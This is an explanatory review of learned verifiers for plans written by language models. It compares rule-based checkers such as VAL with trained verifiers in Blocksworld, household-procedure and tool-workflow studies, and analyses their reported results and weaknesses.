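# Learned verifiers for language-model plans, and whether fine-tuning them improves reliability

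## What a plan verifier checks and how it is used

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Conventional planning programs search for such a sequence. Large language models can also write a plan as a list of steps when given a description of the situation and the goal. The list usually looks sensible, but a step may be impossible at the point where it occurs, or the goal may still be unmet after the last step. A plan verifier is a separate program or model that accepts, rejects or scores the proposed plan. Some verifiers apply written rules, and others are trained on examples. Researchers disagree about how much the trained ones improve the reliability of plans.

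Language models have quickly become far better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 newly generated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, eleven more than the best conventional planner in the comparison. Because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, the researchers ran every plan through an automatic checker and rejected those that failed.

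### A planning problem with four blocks

Blocksworld, a standard test problem, has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. An appendix to *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models* (Arora and Kambhampati, 2023) gives an instance with four blocks. At the start, b1 is on b4, b4 is on b3, b3 is on b2, and b2 is on the table. The goal is to have b1 on b3 and b3 on b4, with b4 and b2 on the table.

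A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The hand has four actions: pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, and stack it on another block. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Unstacking b1 from b4, for example, requires that b1 is on b4, that b1 is clear (nothing sits on it) and that the hand is empty. Afterwards those three facts are false, the hand holds b1, and b4 is clear.

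A valid plan respects every precondition and ends in a state where the goal holds. Eight actions are enough here:

1. Unstack b1 from b4.
2. Put b1 down on the table.
3. Unstack b4 from b3.
4. Put b4 down on the table.
5. Unstack b3 from b2.
6. Stack b3 on b4.
7. Pick up b1.
8. Stack b1 on b3.

No shorter plan exists. b1 must move twice, because b3 is still covered when b1 first comes off the tower. b3 and b4 must each move at least once, and every move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

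A language model might instead start by unstacking b4 from b3, since b4 belongs at the bottom of the new tower. The hand is empty and b4 is on b3, as the move requires, but the move is illegal because b1 is on b4, so b4 is not clear. The plan fails at this first step, however good the later steps are.

### Legal, goal-reaching and good

A verifier may check that each action is legal, that the final state satisfies the goal, or that the plan is of good quality, and a plan can pass one of these checks and fail another. The first six actions above are all legal, but they don't reach the goal because they leave b1 on the table. The plan that Arora and Kambhampati print for this instance is legal and reaches the goal, but it takes forty actions, including picking b1 up from the table and immediately putting it back down. Their training examples came from an agent that chose legal moves at random,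 so the data had no bias towards short plans.

Quality admits of degrees, and Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, put numbers on them. They grade single actions:

| Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|
| Its preconditions fail | 0 |
| Legal, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the best continuation goes back through an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but part of no optimal plan | 0.75 |
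| Part of an optimal plan | 1 |

In the four-block task, unstacking b4 first scores 0 and unstacking b1 first scores 1. Putting b1 straight back on b4 scores 0.5. A score of 0.25 never occurs in Blocksworld, because the hand can undo every move. A model that learns to score each step in this way, in a plan or any other chain of reasoning, is called a process reward model.

### Checkers that apply written rules

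Checking whether a plan is legal and reaches its goal requires no judgement when the rules are written down, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts and the available actions, with their preconditions and effects. For Blocksworld, it states what unstacking requires for any pair of blocks. The task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

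The usual checker is VAL, a program that Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, first developed for a planning competition with several thousand plans to validate. VAL reads the two files and the plan, then simulates the plan one state at a time. Starting from the initial state, it tests whether every precondition of the first action holds. If one does not, the plan fails. Otherwise it computes the next state by removing the facts that the action makes false and adding those it makes true:

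next state = (current state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

VAL then applies the same test to each remaining action in the state left by the one before it, and finally compares the last state with the goal. It stops at step one of the plan that begins by unstacking b4, because the fact "b4 is clear" is missing from the initial state.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, given a correct description of the problem. VAL is considered sound in this literature, though strictly the term fits its procedure better than the program. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse two different facts if their object names joined into the same string, as OA and OB do with O and AOB. They used this bug to build an incorrect plan that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing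 an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition instances. The false acceptance required contrived names and never occurred in the competition problems, so it matters little in practice. Abdulaziz and Lammich still eliminated the problem by writing their own validator and proving it correct with a theorem prover.

The description is a much bigger obstacle. VAL can only apply rules that someone has supplied, and nobody has written them for most everyday tasks, such as booking a caterer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that only sound verifiers should certify plans. They propose that a language model draft the rules and a human expert correct them once for each domain. They also note that people often specify real problems incompletely and leave common sense to fill the gaps. Some goals cannot be written in formal notation at all. Howey and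 colleagues, who worked on planning for space operations, mention goals that are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change. In such cases VAL can still confirm that the plan will execute, but the people involved have to judge whether it serves the unwritten goal.

### Verifiers that learn from examples

A learned verifier is a model, often a language model, trained on many labelled examples of valid and invalid actions or plans. Given a new action or plan, it outputs a verdict or a score without needing a rule file.

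Making a verifier usually involves fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. Each example pairs an action or a plan with the correct verdict. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output moves towards that verdict. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The last checkpoint may not be the best, because a model trained too many times on the same examples starts to memorise them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, called the validation set, to compare checkpoints and choose settings. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, did this with a model that estimates how hard a planning task is. They scored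 it on a validation domain every 200 training rounds and evaluated the best checkpoint instead of the last. Developers usually leave a separate test set untouched until the end. Pisano and Navigli used 85% of their main data for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing.

Trained verifiers came into wide use in 2021 with grade-school mathematics problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest probability, which helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. The labels were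 easy to produce but imperfect, because a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Arora and Kambhampati applied the idea to Blocksworld two years later.

Unlike a sound checker, a learned verifier can be wrong in both directions. It can accept an invalid plan, a false positive, or reject a valid one, a false negative. The two correct outcomes are accepting a valid plan and rejecting an invalid one. A single accuracy figure can hide a great deal about how these four are distributed. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, asked GPT-4, with no special training, to judge 500 plans in a version of Blocksworld that hides the meaning of every action and fact behind unrelated words. They used VAL for the true answers:

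| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans (103) | 3 | 100 |
| Invalid plans (397) | 2 | 395 |

GPT-4 classified 398 of the 500 plans correctly (79.6%), mostly because it rejected almost every plan and most of the plans were invalid. It also rejected nearly all the valid ones. Its precision, the share of accepted plans that are valid, was three out of five.

When a verifier rejects every candidate plan, the system abstains, meaning it returns no plan. Generators seldom abstain by themselves. When Debnath and colleagues renamed the predicates of Blocksworld, the words that describe its facts, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model still attempted a plan every time. Abstention therefore has to come from the verifier. Precision does not measure abstention. If a system faces 100 tasks, returns plans for 60 and gets 57 of those right, its precision is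 95%, but it has solved only 57 of the 100 tasks.

Many learned verifiers output a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for accepting a plan. Raising the threshold generally lets fewer invalid plans through but rejects more valid ones. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Accepting an invalid plan (a false positive) gives a broken plan to whoever must carry it out, while rejecting a valid one (a false negative) may leave the user with no plan at all.

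### Four ways to use the verdict

The most direct use is to filter and resample. In Arora and Kambhampati's system, the generator receives the current state and the goal, then writes one action and the state it expects to follow. The verifier judges the action against the current state. If it accepts the action, the generator continues from the new state. Otherwise, the system discards the whole attempt and starts again from the initial state, for up to 25 attempts. An attempt that opened by unstacking b4 would ideally end there. Going back one step would save work, but the goal may be unreachable from that state. One weakness is that the generator writes each new state, whereas VAL would compute it, so the verifier may judge later actions against an incorrect state. Filtering also works on whole plans. Stechly and colleagues repeated the same request up to 25 times and used a sound checker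 to pick out any correct answer.

In re-ranking, the generator samples several complete plans, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the plan with the highest score, as in the mathematics work. Unless the designer adds a minimum score, the system returns a plan even when all of them are invalid. Sampling more candidates also raises the chance that a wrong one will score well. Cobbe and colleagues saw results improve up to 400 solutions per problem and then decline.

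A verifier can also guide the search while a plan is still incomplete. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, did this for database queries and short Python programs, treating each clause or line as a step. Their procedure keeps a list of partial plans with scores and repeats the following:

1. Take the partial plan with the highest score.
2. Ask the generator for possible next steps.
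3. Let the generator complete the plan from each of those steps.
4. Score the completed versions, and give each new step the best score among its completions.
5. Put the extended plans back in the list, and stop once a complete plan is among them.

The completions in step 3 cost time, but in preliminary trials language models struggled to judge partial plans directly.

The remaining use is repair, in which the generator gets its plan back and revises it. Chen and colleagues used only scores as feedback. They sampled several revisions in each round, kept the best, and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row. Feedback can also identify the errors. Stechly and colleagues compared a message stating only that the plan is wrong with one identifying the first error and one listing all of them. A verifier that outputs only a number cannot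 locate an error, but a rule-based checker finds it while simulating the plan. VAL has an option that lists the conditions a failed action still needs, but not the actions that would achieve them. For the plan that starts by unstacking b4, the advice would be to make b4 clear, and the generator would have to work out that this means moving b1.

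## The case for training a verifier: illegal moves in Blocksworld

Arora and Kambhampati turned to a verifier because fine-tuning a language model to plan hadn't worked well enough. A few months earlier, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, fine-tuned on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, solved only 82 of 500 new ones. Arora and Kambhampati fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and looked at why its plans failed. They concluded that such models are "bad at capturing pre-conditions of actions", meaning that even a model trained only on legal moves often proposes illegal ones.

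If illegal moves are the main fault, a second model that can't plan might still fix much of the problem. To recognise an illegal move, it needs only the current state and the proposed action. It doesn't have to know the goal or look ahead.

### Two models from one set of random walks

Both models learned from the same data. Arora and Kambhampati generated 10,000 starting arrangements of three to eight blocks and had an agent take random walks from them, each with up to 20 legal moves and no repeated states. This gave them about 61,000 trajectories (records of the states and actions in each walk), plus 6,000 more for validation. The agent had no goal, so they treated the last state of each walk as its goal, which made every walk a successful plan without anyone having to solve a planning problem.

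The generator learned to write each move and the resulting state from only the goal and the current state. It doesn't need the earlier moves, because the current state determines which actions are legal. Leaving them out keeps the input short, so the time to write a plan grows in proportion to the plan's length rather than the square of its length.

The verifier needed examples of both valid and invalid actions. Every move in the walks was legal, so the walks supplied only valid examples. Arora and Kambhampati made the invalid ones by pairing each state with an action drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. They labelled all of these pairs invalid, though they acknowledged that a few would be legal by chance.

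### What became of the illegal plans

The test used 200 new problems. Each goal came from the second half of a random walk of up to 30 moves, so that reaching it would take some work. The system had up to 25 attempts per problem, with at most 40 actions in each, whether or not it used the verifier. The generator alone returned the first plan whose last written state matched the goal. When the verifier was used, it also had to accept every action in the plan.

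| | Solved | Illegal plan returned | No plan returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 75 (37.5%) | 105 (52.5%) | 20 (10%) |
| Generator and verifier | 131 (65.5%) | 10 (5%) | 59 (29.5%) |

Arora and Kambhampati give the percentages in the first two columns. The last column follows by subtraction, assuming each problem has exactly one of the three outcomes. They list these three as the possible outcomes, though a plan could in principle contain only legal actions and still miss the goal if the generator wrote down a wrong state along the way. They also describe the 52.5% as a share of all problems but the 5% as a share of the proposed plans. On a literal reading, the verifier let through about seven illegal plans instead of ten, and the system returned nothing for 62 problems, which makes little difference.

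The verifier cut the number of illegal plans by 95, or 47.5 percentage points. Solutions rose by 56 (28 points) and abstentions by 39 (19.5 points), so roughly three fifths of the net drop in illegal plans was offset by solutions and two fifths by abstentions. These totals don't show how the result changed for any particular problem. Precision rose from about 42% (75 of 180) to 93% (131 of 141).

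A gain of 28 points on 200 problems is far too large to be due to chance, as the standard error of the difference is about five points. The cause of the 59 abstentions is less clear. The generator may never have found a legal route to the goal, or the verifier may have rejected good plans. The paper gives no error rate for the verifier alone. Arora and Kambhampati also did not test the system with an exact checker in place of the verifier. That test would have separated the two causes, and it is easy to run because Blocksworld has written rules.

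Wrongful rejections could well matter here, because the risk of one grows with the length of the plan. If the verifier rejects one legal action in fifty, independently at each step, a legal plan of eight actions passes 85% of the time, but one of 40 actions passes only 45% of the time (0.98 to the power of 40). A generator trained on random walks writes many long plans.

### More attempts, and more varied ones

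Arora and Kambhampati also tested both systems with 1, 8, 16 and 25 attempts. The generator alone solved more problems with more attempts up to around 16, then levelled off, while the system with the verifier was still improving at 25.

The stopping rule probably explains most of this. Without the verifier, the generator stops as soon as it writes a state that matches the goal, even if it made an illegal move to get there, and leaves its remaining attempts unused. More attempts therefore help only on problems where it hasn't yet written such a state. The verifier rejects some of the illegal plans, so the search continues.

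Extra attempts help little if they all produce the same plan. The sampling temperature controls how much they vary. At a low temperature the generator nearly always picks its most likely next word, and at a higher one it picks unlikely words more often. Arora and Kambhampati used a temperature of 1 for the main test and then tried 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. The share of problems solved rose and then fell as the temperature increased. At 0.2 the generator made far fewer illegal moves, which surprised them, but its plans varied little, so a retry was likely to repeat much of the failed plan. At 1.1 its plans varied more but contained more illegal moves. They suggest choosing the temperature on a validation set.

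Restarting from the beginning after every rejection may also have wasted attempts, because in Blocksworld the goal can become unreachable only if the generator has written down an impossible state. A full restart does clear such errors.

### Which model to start from

Arora and Kambhampati trained one verifier starting from plain GPT-2 and another starting from the generator, which had already learned to write Blocksworld moves. The main results above come from the verifier that started as the generator. The one that started as plain GPT-2 did slightly worse, with 63.5% of problems solved and 10.5% ending in an illegal plan.

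They say that starting from the generator "generalizes better", but the evidence is weak. The verifiers differ by four solved problems out of 200, and another training run could easily reverse that. The difference in illegal plans, 10 against 21, is more interesting, though the paper reports only one result for each verifier. The verifier that started from plain GPT-2 was also more permissive. By the same subtraction, it left 52 problems without a plan, while the other left 59.

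(The paper's second table prints the illegal rate of the better verifier as 0.5, where the first table has 0.05. The larger number must be a slip, since 65.5% solved and 50% illegal would come to more than 100%. The printed pseudocode also swaps two limits, allowing 40 attempts of 25 actions each. The 40-action plan in the appendix suggests that the actual program followed the text.)

There is better evidence that a trained planner already contains the information a verifier needs. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Google model on valid plans only. They stopped each of its plans at a random point, listed every possible next action, legal or not, and recorded the model's internal activations for each one. A linear classifier separated legal from illegal actions almost perfectly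 using those activations.

The model's output probabilities were a much worse guide to which actions were legal. In models trained on efficient Blocksworld plans, they ranked every legal action above every illegal one in only 9% of test cases. So a generator can make mistakes even when it contains the information needed to avoid them, and training it further as a verifier is one way to extract that information. Arora and Kambhampati's explanation, that the generator has a head start from a related task, is therefore plausible, but these results don't show that the head start helped GPT-2 much.

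### Are random negatives good enough?

Pairing states with random actions takes almost no effort, and most of the resulting pairs are illegal. With four blocks, there are 32 candidate actions: four pick-ups, four put-downs, twelve ways to stack one block on another and twelve ways to unstack. When the blocks stand in a single tower, the only legal action is to unstack the top block.

But many of these negatives are very easy. The hand alternates between lifting and releasing in the walks, so a random action drawn from them lifts with a full hand or releases with an empty one about half the time. A model could reject all of those by checking only whether the hand is empty. Other negatives name a block that doesn't exist in the problem, because the data mix problems of different sizes. A fine-tuned generator probably makes subtler mistakes, such as unstacking b4 from b3 while b1 still sits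 on b4. Two of the three preconditions hold in that case, and the training data would include one like it only by chance.

Near misses are harder for other trained verifiers. Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to score actions in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. With ordinary valid-or-invalid training, the model ranked the right action first in 97.8% of cases when the alternatives were actions the simulator had clearly rejected. When the alternatives differed from the right action by one word, such as cooling the water instead of heating it, the figure fell to 86.5%. Training the model to rank the valid action above 16 invalid ones at once raised the near-miss figure to 93.2%. There were only 74 near-miss cases, so this improvement amounts to five of them. The drop from 97.8% is still substantial, especially as random guessing did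 much better on the near misses (59.5% against 28.9%).

Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, built harder negative examples for a model that ranks actions. They replaced an action with its opposite, swapped its objects, or substituted another object. Without these examples, the share of large Blocksworld problems their system solved fell from 56% to 36%, while its results on a ferry-loading domain stayed at 100%. This is indirect evidence, because a planning tool had already removed the illegal actions and the model only had to pick the useful ones.

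The 5% figure still holds, because Arora and Kambhampati measured it on plans that the generator wrote, including any near misses. Training on easy negatives would be a serious problem if they had also tested the verifier on easy negatives and reported a high accuracy. Random negatives seem to have been good enough for a small domain with four kinds of action, though harder ones might have removed some of the remaining errors.

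The negatives that happen to be legal do limited harm. When four blocks lie on the table and the hand is empty, the only legal moves are the four pick-ups. A random walk chooses each about equally often, so picking up b1 appears as a valid example in about a quarter of the visits to this state. It appears as an invalid example only when the random draw produces that exact action, probably a few percent of the time. A model that fits these labels well will still score the move far above one half.

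This reasoning depends on the walks being random. An efficient planner skips many legal moves, and a legal move that rarely appears as a valid example becomes harder to tell from an illegal one. In the experiment by Emami and colleagues, models trained on plain random walks ranked every legal Blocksworld action above every illegal one in 80% of cases, compared with 9% for models trained on efficient plans. Those models were generators, not verifiers, but the result suggests that the choice of trajectories matters more than Arora and Kambhampati imply when they remark that any planner could supply them.

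### What the verifier never checks

Nothing checks the states that the generator writes. Suppose it correctly unstacks b1 from b4 but then writes a next state in which the hand is empty. If it then proposes to unstack b4 from b3, even a perfect verifier would accept the move, because it is legal in the written state. But the hand is actually still holding b1, so the plan is invalid. The goal test has the same weakness, because it uses the generator's last written state.

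Nobody knows how many of the ten illegal plans arose in this way. Emami and colleagues trained some of their models to write the state after every action, much as Arora and Kambhampati's generator does, and counted the Blocksworld plans that contained a wrong state. The average share was 15% for models trained on plain random walks, 3% for efficient plans and close to zero for random walks without repeated states. The last result is reassuring because that data is the closest to what Arora and Kambhampati used, but their model, GPT-2, is far weaker and their problems had up to eight blocks instead of five. A program that applied the rules would avoid such errors, but it could also check the preconditions, which would make a learned verifier unnecessary.

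The verifier can't assess plan quality, because its input doesn't include the goal. For example, the forty-action plan for the four-block task needs only eight actions. The generator has all four blocks on the table after ten actions, and four more would reach the goal: pick up b3, stack it on b4, pick up b1, stack it on b3. Instead it takes another thirty, many of them spent moving b2 on and off the other blocks, and reaches the goal exactly at the limit. All the moves were legal, so the verifier was right to accept them. Arora and Kambhampati say that training on near-optimal plans would help. It may help the generator, but for the reason above it could make the verifier worse at recognising legal moves.

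### Beyond one domain and one small model

The experiment covers only Blocksworld and GPT-2. Arora and Kambhampati note that their verifier can produce both false positives and false negatives. They leave open whether the method works with models as large as GPT-3 or GPT-4, whether the verifier's feedback could help the generator while it is planning, and whether a prompt alone could turn a large model into a verifier. GPT-4 later rejected almost every valid plan in the disguised version of Blocksworld, which was discouraging early evidence on the last question.

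No one appears to have repeated the experiment. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, cite it as one of the very first uses of language models for planning and credit it with results on several domains, although it covered only one.

The closest parallel came a few months later, when Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, also trained a small model to judge whether an action is feasible. They too had only successful trajectories to learn from. For each valid action, they took one negative from a different trajectory and one from another step of the same trajectory. The second kind is likely to be harder to tell from the valid action, because it tends to involve the same objects. Their system multiplies the feasibility score by the language model's probability for the action and picks the candidate with the highest product,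 rather than vetoing any action. They added another model that estimates how directly an action leads to the goal, which Arora and Kambhampati's verifier does not judge.

The results varied widely by task. In a grid world where an agent has to fetch objects from locked rooms, the feasibility score raised the number of successful plans from 62 to 81 out of 100. It made almost no difference when the task was to put blocks into bowls. On a version of the bowls task with unfamiliar colours and more blocks, it made results much worse, cutting one language model's successes from 94 to 26.

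Another way to address illegal moves is to train the generator to check its own actions. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes training a model to write out each action's preconditions and confirm them against the current state before moving on. For example, to pick up block b, the model writes that b must be clear and on the table and that the hand must be empty, then checks all three conditions. This removes the need for a second model, but the same network now both proposes and checks each action.

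Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, kept the verifier separate and gave it a larger job. Their models, which share GPT-2's design, read the initial state, the whole plan and the goal, and then output a single verdict. The verifier has to work out the intermediate states for itself, so a generator's miswritten state can't mislead it. Sarrof and colleagues also gave a mathematical account of when this is learnable. In many domains an action always changes every fact listed in its effects. Blocksworld is one of them: unstacking b1 from b4 always makes three facts false and two facts true. A verifier can then find out whether a fact holds at any point by counting:

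(1 if the fact was true at the start, otherwise 0) + (times an action made it true) − (times an action made it false)

The fact holds if the total is one and fails if it is zero. Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, are good at this counting, and Sarrof and colleagues proved that under certain idealised conditions they can learn it from short plans and apply it to longer ones. Some other domains let an action "add" a fact that is already true. Counting then gives the wrong answer, and the verifier must instead find the last action that affected the fact, a method that is much harder to learn from short plans and apply to longer ones.

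The verifiers were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the domains where counting is enough to check a plan. It declined with length in a domain with redundant additions, and was no better than chance in a puzzle where the effect of pressing a light depends on which lights are already on. Blocksworld was not among the test domains, but by this account it is one of the easier domains for learning to recognize a legal plan.

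## The case for training where no formal rules exist: everyday plans and tool workflows

In Blocksworld, the alternative to a learned verifier is a program that can check the same plan exactly. Everyday plans have no such program because nobody has written down their preconditions formally. For brushing one's teeth, these would include having toothpaste on the brush before it goes in the mouth, along with everything else the plan depends on. Someone could write those rules, but the next household task would need new ones.

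Formal rules can only partly check a chain of software tools. Each tool declares the types of data it takes and produces, so a program can confirm that an image goes to a tool that accepts images, but not that it is the right image. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty plan in which all the types match, but a poster goes to the tool meant for a chart and vice versa.

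People have recorded plenty of good plans in areas where they never recorded the rules. A model can learn from those plans which steps usually come first and which are essential. It will make mistakes, but pointing out that a sound checker would do better is a weak objection where no sound checker exists. The strongest form of this argument for training is that a learned verifier is the only automatic check available other than checking interface types.

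A language model can judge plans without special training, so training is not quite the only option. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), untrained models judged household action sequences written by people. Depending on the model, they caught up to 80% of the faulty actions (recall), and up to 100% of the actions they flagged were faulty (precision).

A planner can also write its own checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the model that divides up a task also writes a test for each part, either as Python code or as plain instructions to a judge. This system solved 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 28.4% for a similar system whose judge checked each part against only that part's instructions. However, the tests run on each part's output, so they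 come too late to prevent an action that can't be undone. A trained verifier has to beat these alternatives as well as no check at all.

### Household procedures

In *PLASMA*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) tried to get small language models to write everyday plans as well as GPT-3. They fine-tuned Google's T5 model in three sizes (770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters) on about 58,000 plans written by a smaller version of GPT-3. The resulting plans were often poor. For the goal "brush all teeth", the smallest model wrote "Get toothbrush" six times and then "Brush all teeth".

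Their verifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model better suited to classifying text than to writing it. It reads the goal, the steps so far and a proposed next step, then outputs a score between 0 and 1. Brahman and colleagues had only 3,000 human-written plans to train it on, all of them good, but they turned these into 47,000 examples. The real next steps served as valid examples. To make invalid ones, they damaged the plans in three ways:

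- Reordering: they swapped two steps, either neighbours or steps further apart.
- Repeating: they offered an earlier step again as the next one.
- Skipping: they offered a later step too soon, leaving out what should come before it.

Language models do make these mistakes, which is an advantage over pairing states with random actions, as Arora and Kambhampati did. But the labels are less reliable, because many steps in an everyday plan can go in either order. Someone can fetch the toothbrush or the toothpaste first, yet swapping the two produces an example labelled invalid. The verifier reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 78% on held-out examples, and some of its apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

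The verifier works inside a search. At each step the generator proposes ten continuations of each partial plan, and the system keeps the five best extended plans according to this score:

score = α × log(generator's probability for the plan so far) + (1 − α) × log(verifier's score for the newest step)

The system adjusts the generator's term for length and sets α to 0.5 for ordinary plans, which weights the generator and verifier equally. Suppose one continuation has a generator probability of 0.4 and a verifier score of 0.1, while another has 0.2 and 0.8. Their totals are about −1.61 and −0.92, so the system ranks the second higher. Equal weighting gives the same ranking as multiplying the generator's probability by the verifier's score, much as SayCanPay does. The verifier never rules out a continuation, so the system always returns a plan.

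Crowdworkers rated plans for 250 goals on a five-point scale. Their average ratings for overall quality were:

| Generator | Ordinary search | Search with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 3.17 | 4.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 billion | 3.83 | 4.35 | 0.52 |
| 11 billion | 4.03 | 4.39 | 0.36 |

Even the smallest gain is probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals for the 11-billion-parameter model don't overlap (3.85 to 4.20 without the verifier, 4.23 to 4.54 with it).

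Small generators gained more partly because they had more room to improve. All three sizes ended up close to 4.3 or 4.4, and human-written plans scored only 4.57. Small generators also make more of the mistakes the verifier is trained to catch. For example, the repeated-step examples teach it to catch a plan that says "Get toothbrush" six times. A better generator makes fewer errors of this kind, and its other errors are less likely to resemble the damaged plans used in training. The largest version of GPT-3 scored at least 4.84 without a verifier, so for everyday plans in plain English, a bigger generator was already the better remedy in 2023, if one could afford it.

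It's also unclear how much of the 1.11-point gain came from the verifier. Its share could be anywhere from most of the gain to rather little, because the new search adds randomly sampled continuations as well as the verifier. Ordinary beam search looks for the most probable text, which tends to make language models repeat themselves, so random sampling alone could break up a run of identical steps. Setting α to 1 would keep the new search and remove the verifier's influence, but the ratings don't include that condition.

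A test in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, adds a more objective measure. Brahman and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter generator and the verifier on about 4,000 examples for this setting and tested them on 88 goals. Adding the verifier raised executability, or how often the plans ran, from 76% to 94%. Correctness, or how often human judges thought the actions accomplished the task, rose only from 41.4% to 43.7%, a difference of about two goals.

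### Plans as graphs of tool calls

GNNVerifier is a more elaborate attempt, aimed at requests that need several software tools. One request in its test data is to add reverb to a recorded narration, mix it with background music, make a waveform image of the result, add colour to the image, and search for similar images online. The planner has to choose a tool for each step and connect the outputs to the right inputs.

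Hao and colleagues represent the plan as a graph, with a node for each tool call and a link wherever one call leads to the next. Each node contains the text of the step, a description of the tool, and a measure of how well the step fits that tool compared with similar tools. Each link records whether the types match, how often the two tools follow each other in the training plans, and how often those plans put one or two other tools between them. The last number helps detect a missing step.

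A graph neural network then processes the plan in three rounds. In each round, it updates its representation of every node using the neighbouring nodes and links, so by the end the representation of a tool call depends on calls up to three links away. The network outputs a score for the whole plan, the risk that each step uses the wrong tool, and the risk that each link skips something.

The benchmarks supply correct plans but no marked errors, so Hao and colleagues, like Brahman and colleagues, introduce errors into the correct plans. They make two to four bad copies of each plan, usually with one edit and never more than three. Half of the edits replace a tool with a wrong one, most often one of the ten whose descriptions are closest to the original's. The other half remove steps, either by deleting a stretch of the plan or by compressing it into one tool. They discard any edit that would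 cause a type mismatch. A type checker would therefore pass every damaged plan, so the verifier has to learn differences between good and bad plans other than type errors.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to score whole plans against a target that falls as the damage increases:

target = exp(−damage / τ)

An undamaged plan has a target of 1. With τ at 0.6, damage of 0.6 gives a target of 0.37 and damage of 1.2 gives 0.14. Deleting a long stretch, or a tool closely related to the request, counts as more damage. The network also learns to rank lightly damaged copies of a plan above badly damaged ones. In the second stage, Hao and colleagues freeze most of the network and train only its last layer and the small output modules, or heads, that estimate step and link risks. The labels are easy to supply because the program that damaged the plan recorded where it did so.

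When a new plan scores below a threshold, a language model tries to repair it. The model receives up to three risky steps and three risky links, with a shortlist of three tools for each, and may make at most three edits, each replacing or inserting a tool. The verifier then scores the repaired plan. The system keeps the repair only if the score has gone up, and it has no option to abstain here either.

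### What the repairs achieved

The main measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of plans whose tools and links are all the same as in a reference plan. Each of the four datasets has 500 test requests. These are the results in per cent when GPT-4o writes the whole plan in one go:

| Dataset | No verifier | VeriPlan | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (chains of AI models) | 34.2 | 34.8 | 43.8 |
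| Multimedia (editing and converting files) | 49.6 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| DailyLife (shopping, search and other services) | 72.8 | 72.8 | 78.76 |
| UltraTool (a larger collection of tools) | 36.8 | 42.4 | 42.8 |

VeriPlan is a rule-based system that checks plans against explicit constraints. In this comparison, its only rule was that each link must appear in the graph of type-compatible tools. The comparison therefore gives a fair picture of how an interface check performs, but it doesn't test what VeriPlan could do with richer rules.

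On UltraTool, the interface check did nearly as well as the trained verifier, with a difference of 0.4 points, or two requests out of 500. VeriPlan was ahead on partial credit, scoring 78.26 against 76.89 for choosing the right tools and 53.89 against 52.82 for the right links. GPT-4o evidently made many type errors with this larger collection, which a simple rule can catch. The trained verifier had a clear advantage where the interface check found little to correct, as on HuggingFace.

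Asking GPT-4o to revise its own plan without any diagnosis lowered accuracy on all four datasets, including to 31.2% on HuggingFace and from 72.8% to 48.2% on DailyLife. This supports training a verifier over simply asking the model to try again, though GNNVerifier also benefits from allowing only a few small edits.

Hao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the second stage of training, accuracy on HuggingFace was 35.4%, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. A low score for the whole plan indicates that something is wrong but doesn't help the language model find the error. Removing either the step risks or the link risks gave an accuracy of 34.8%.

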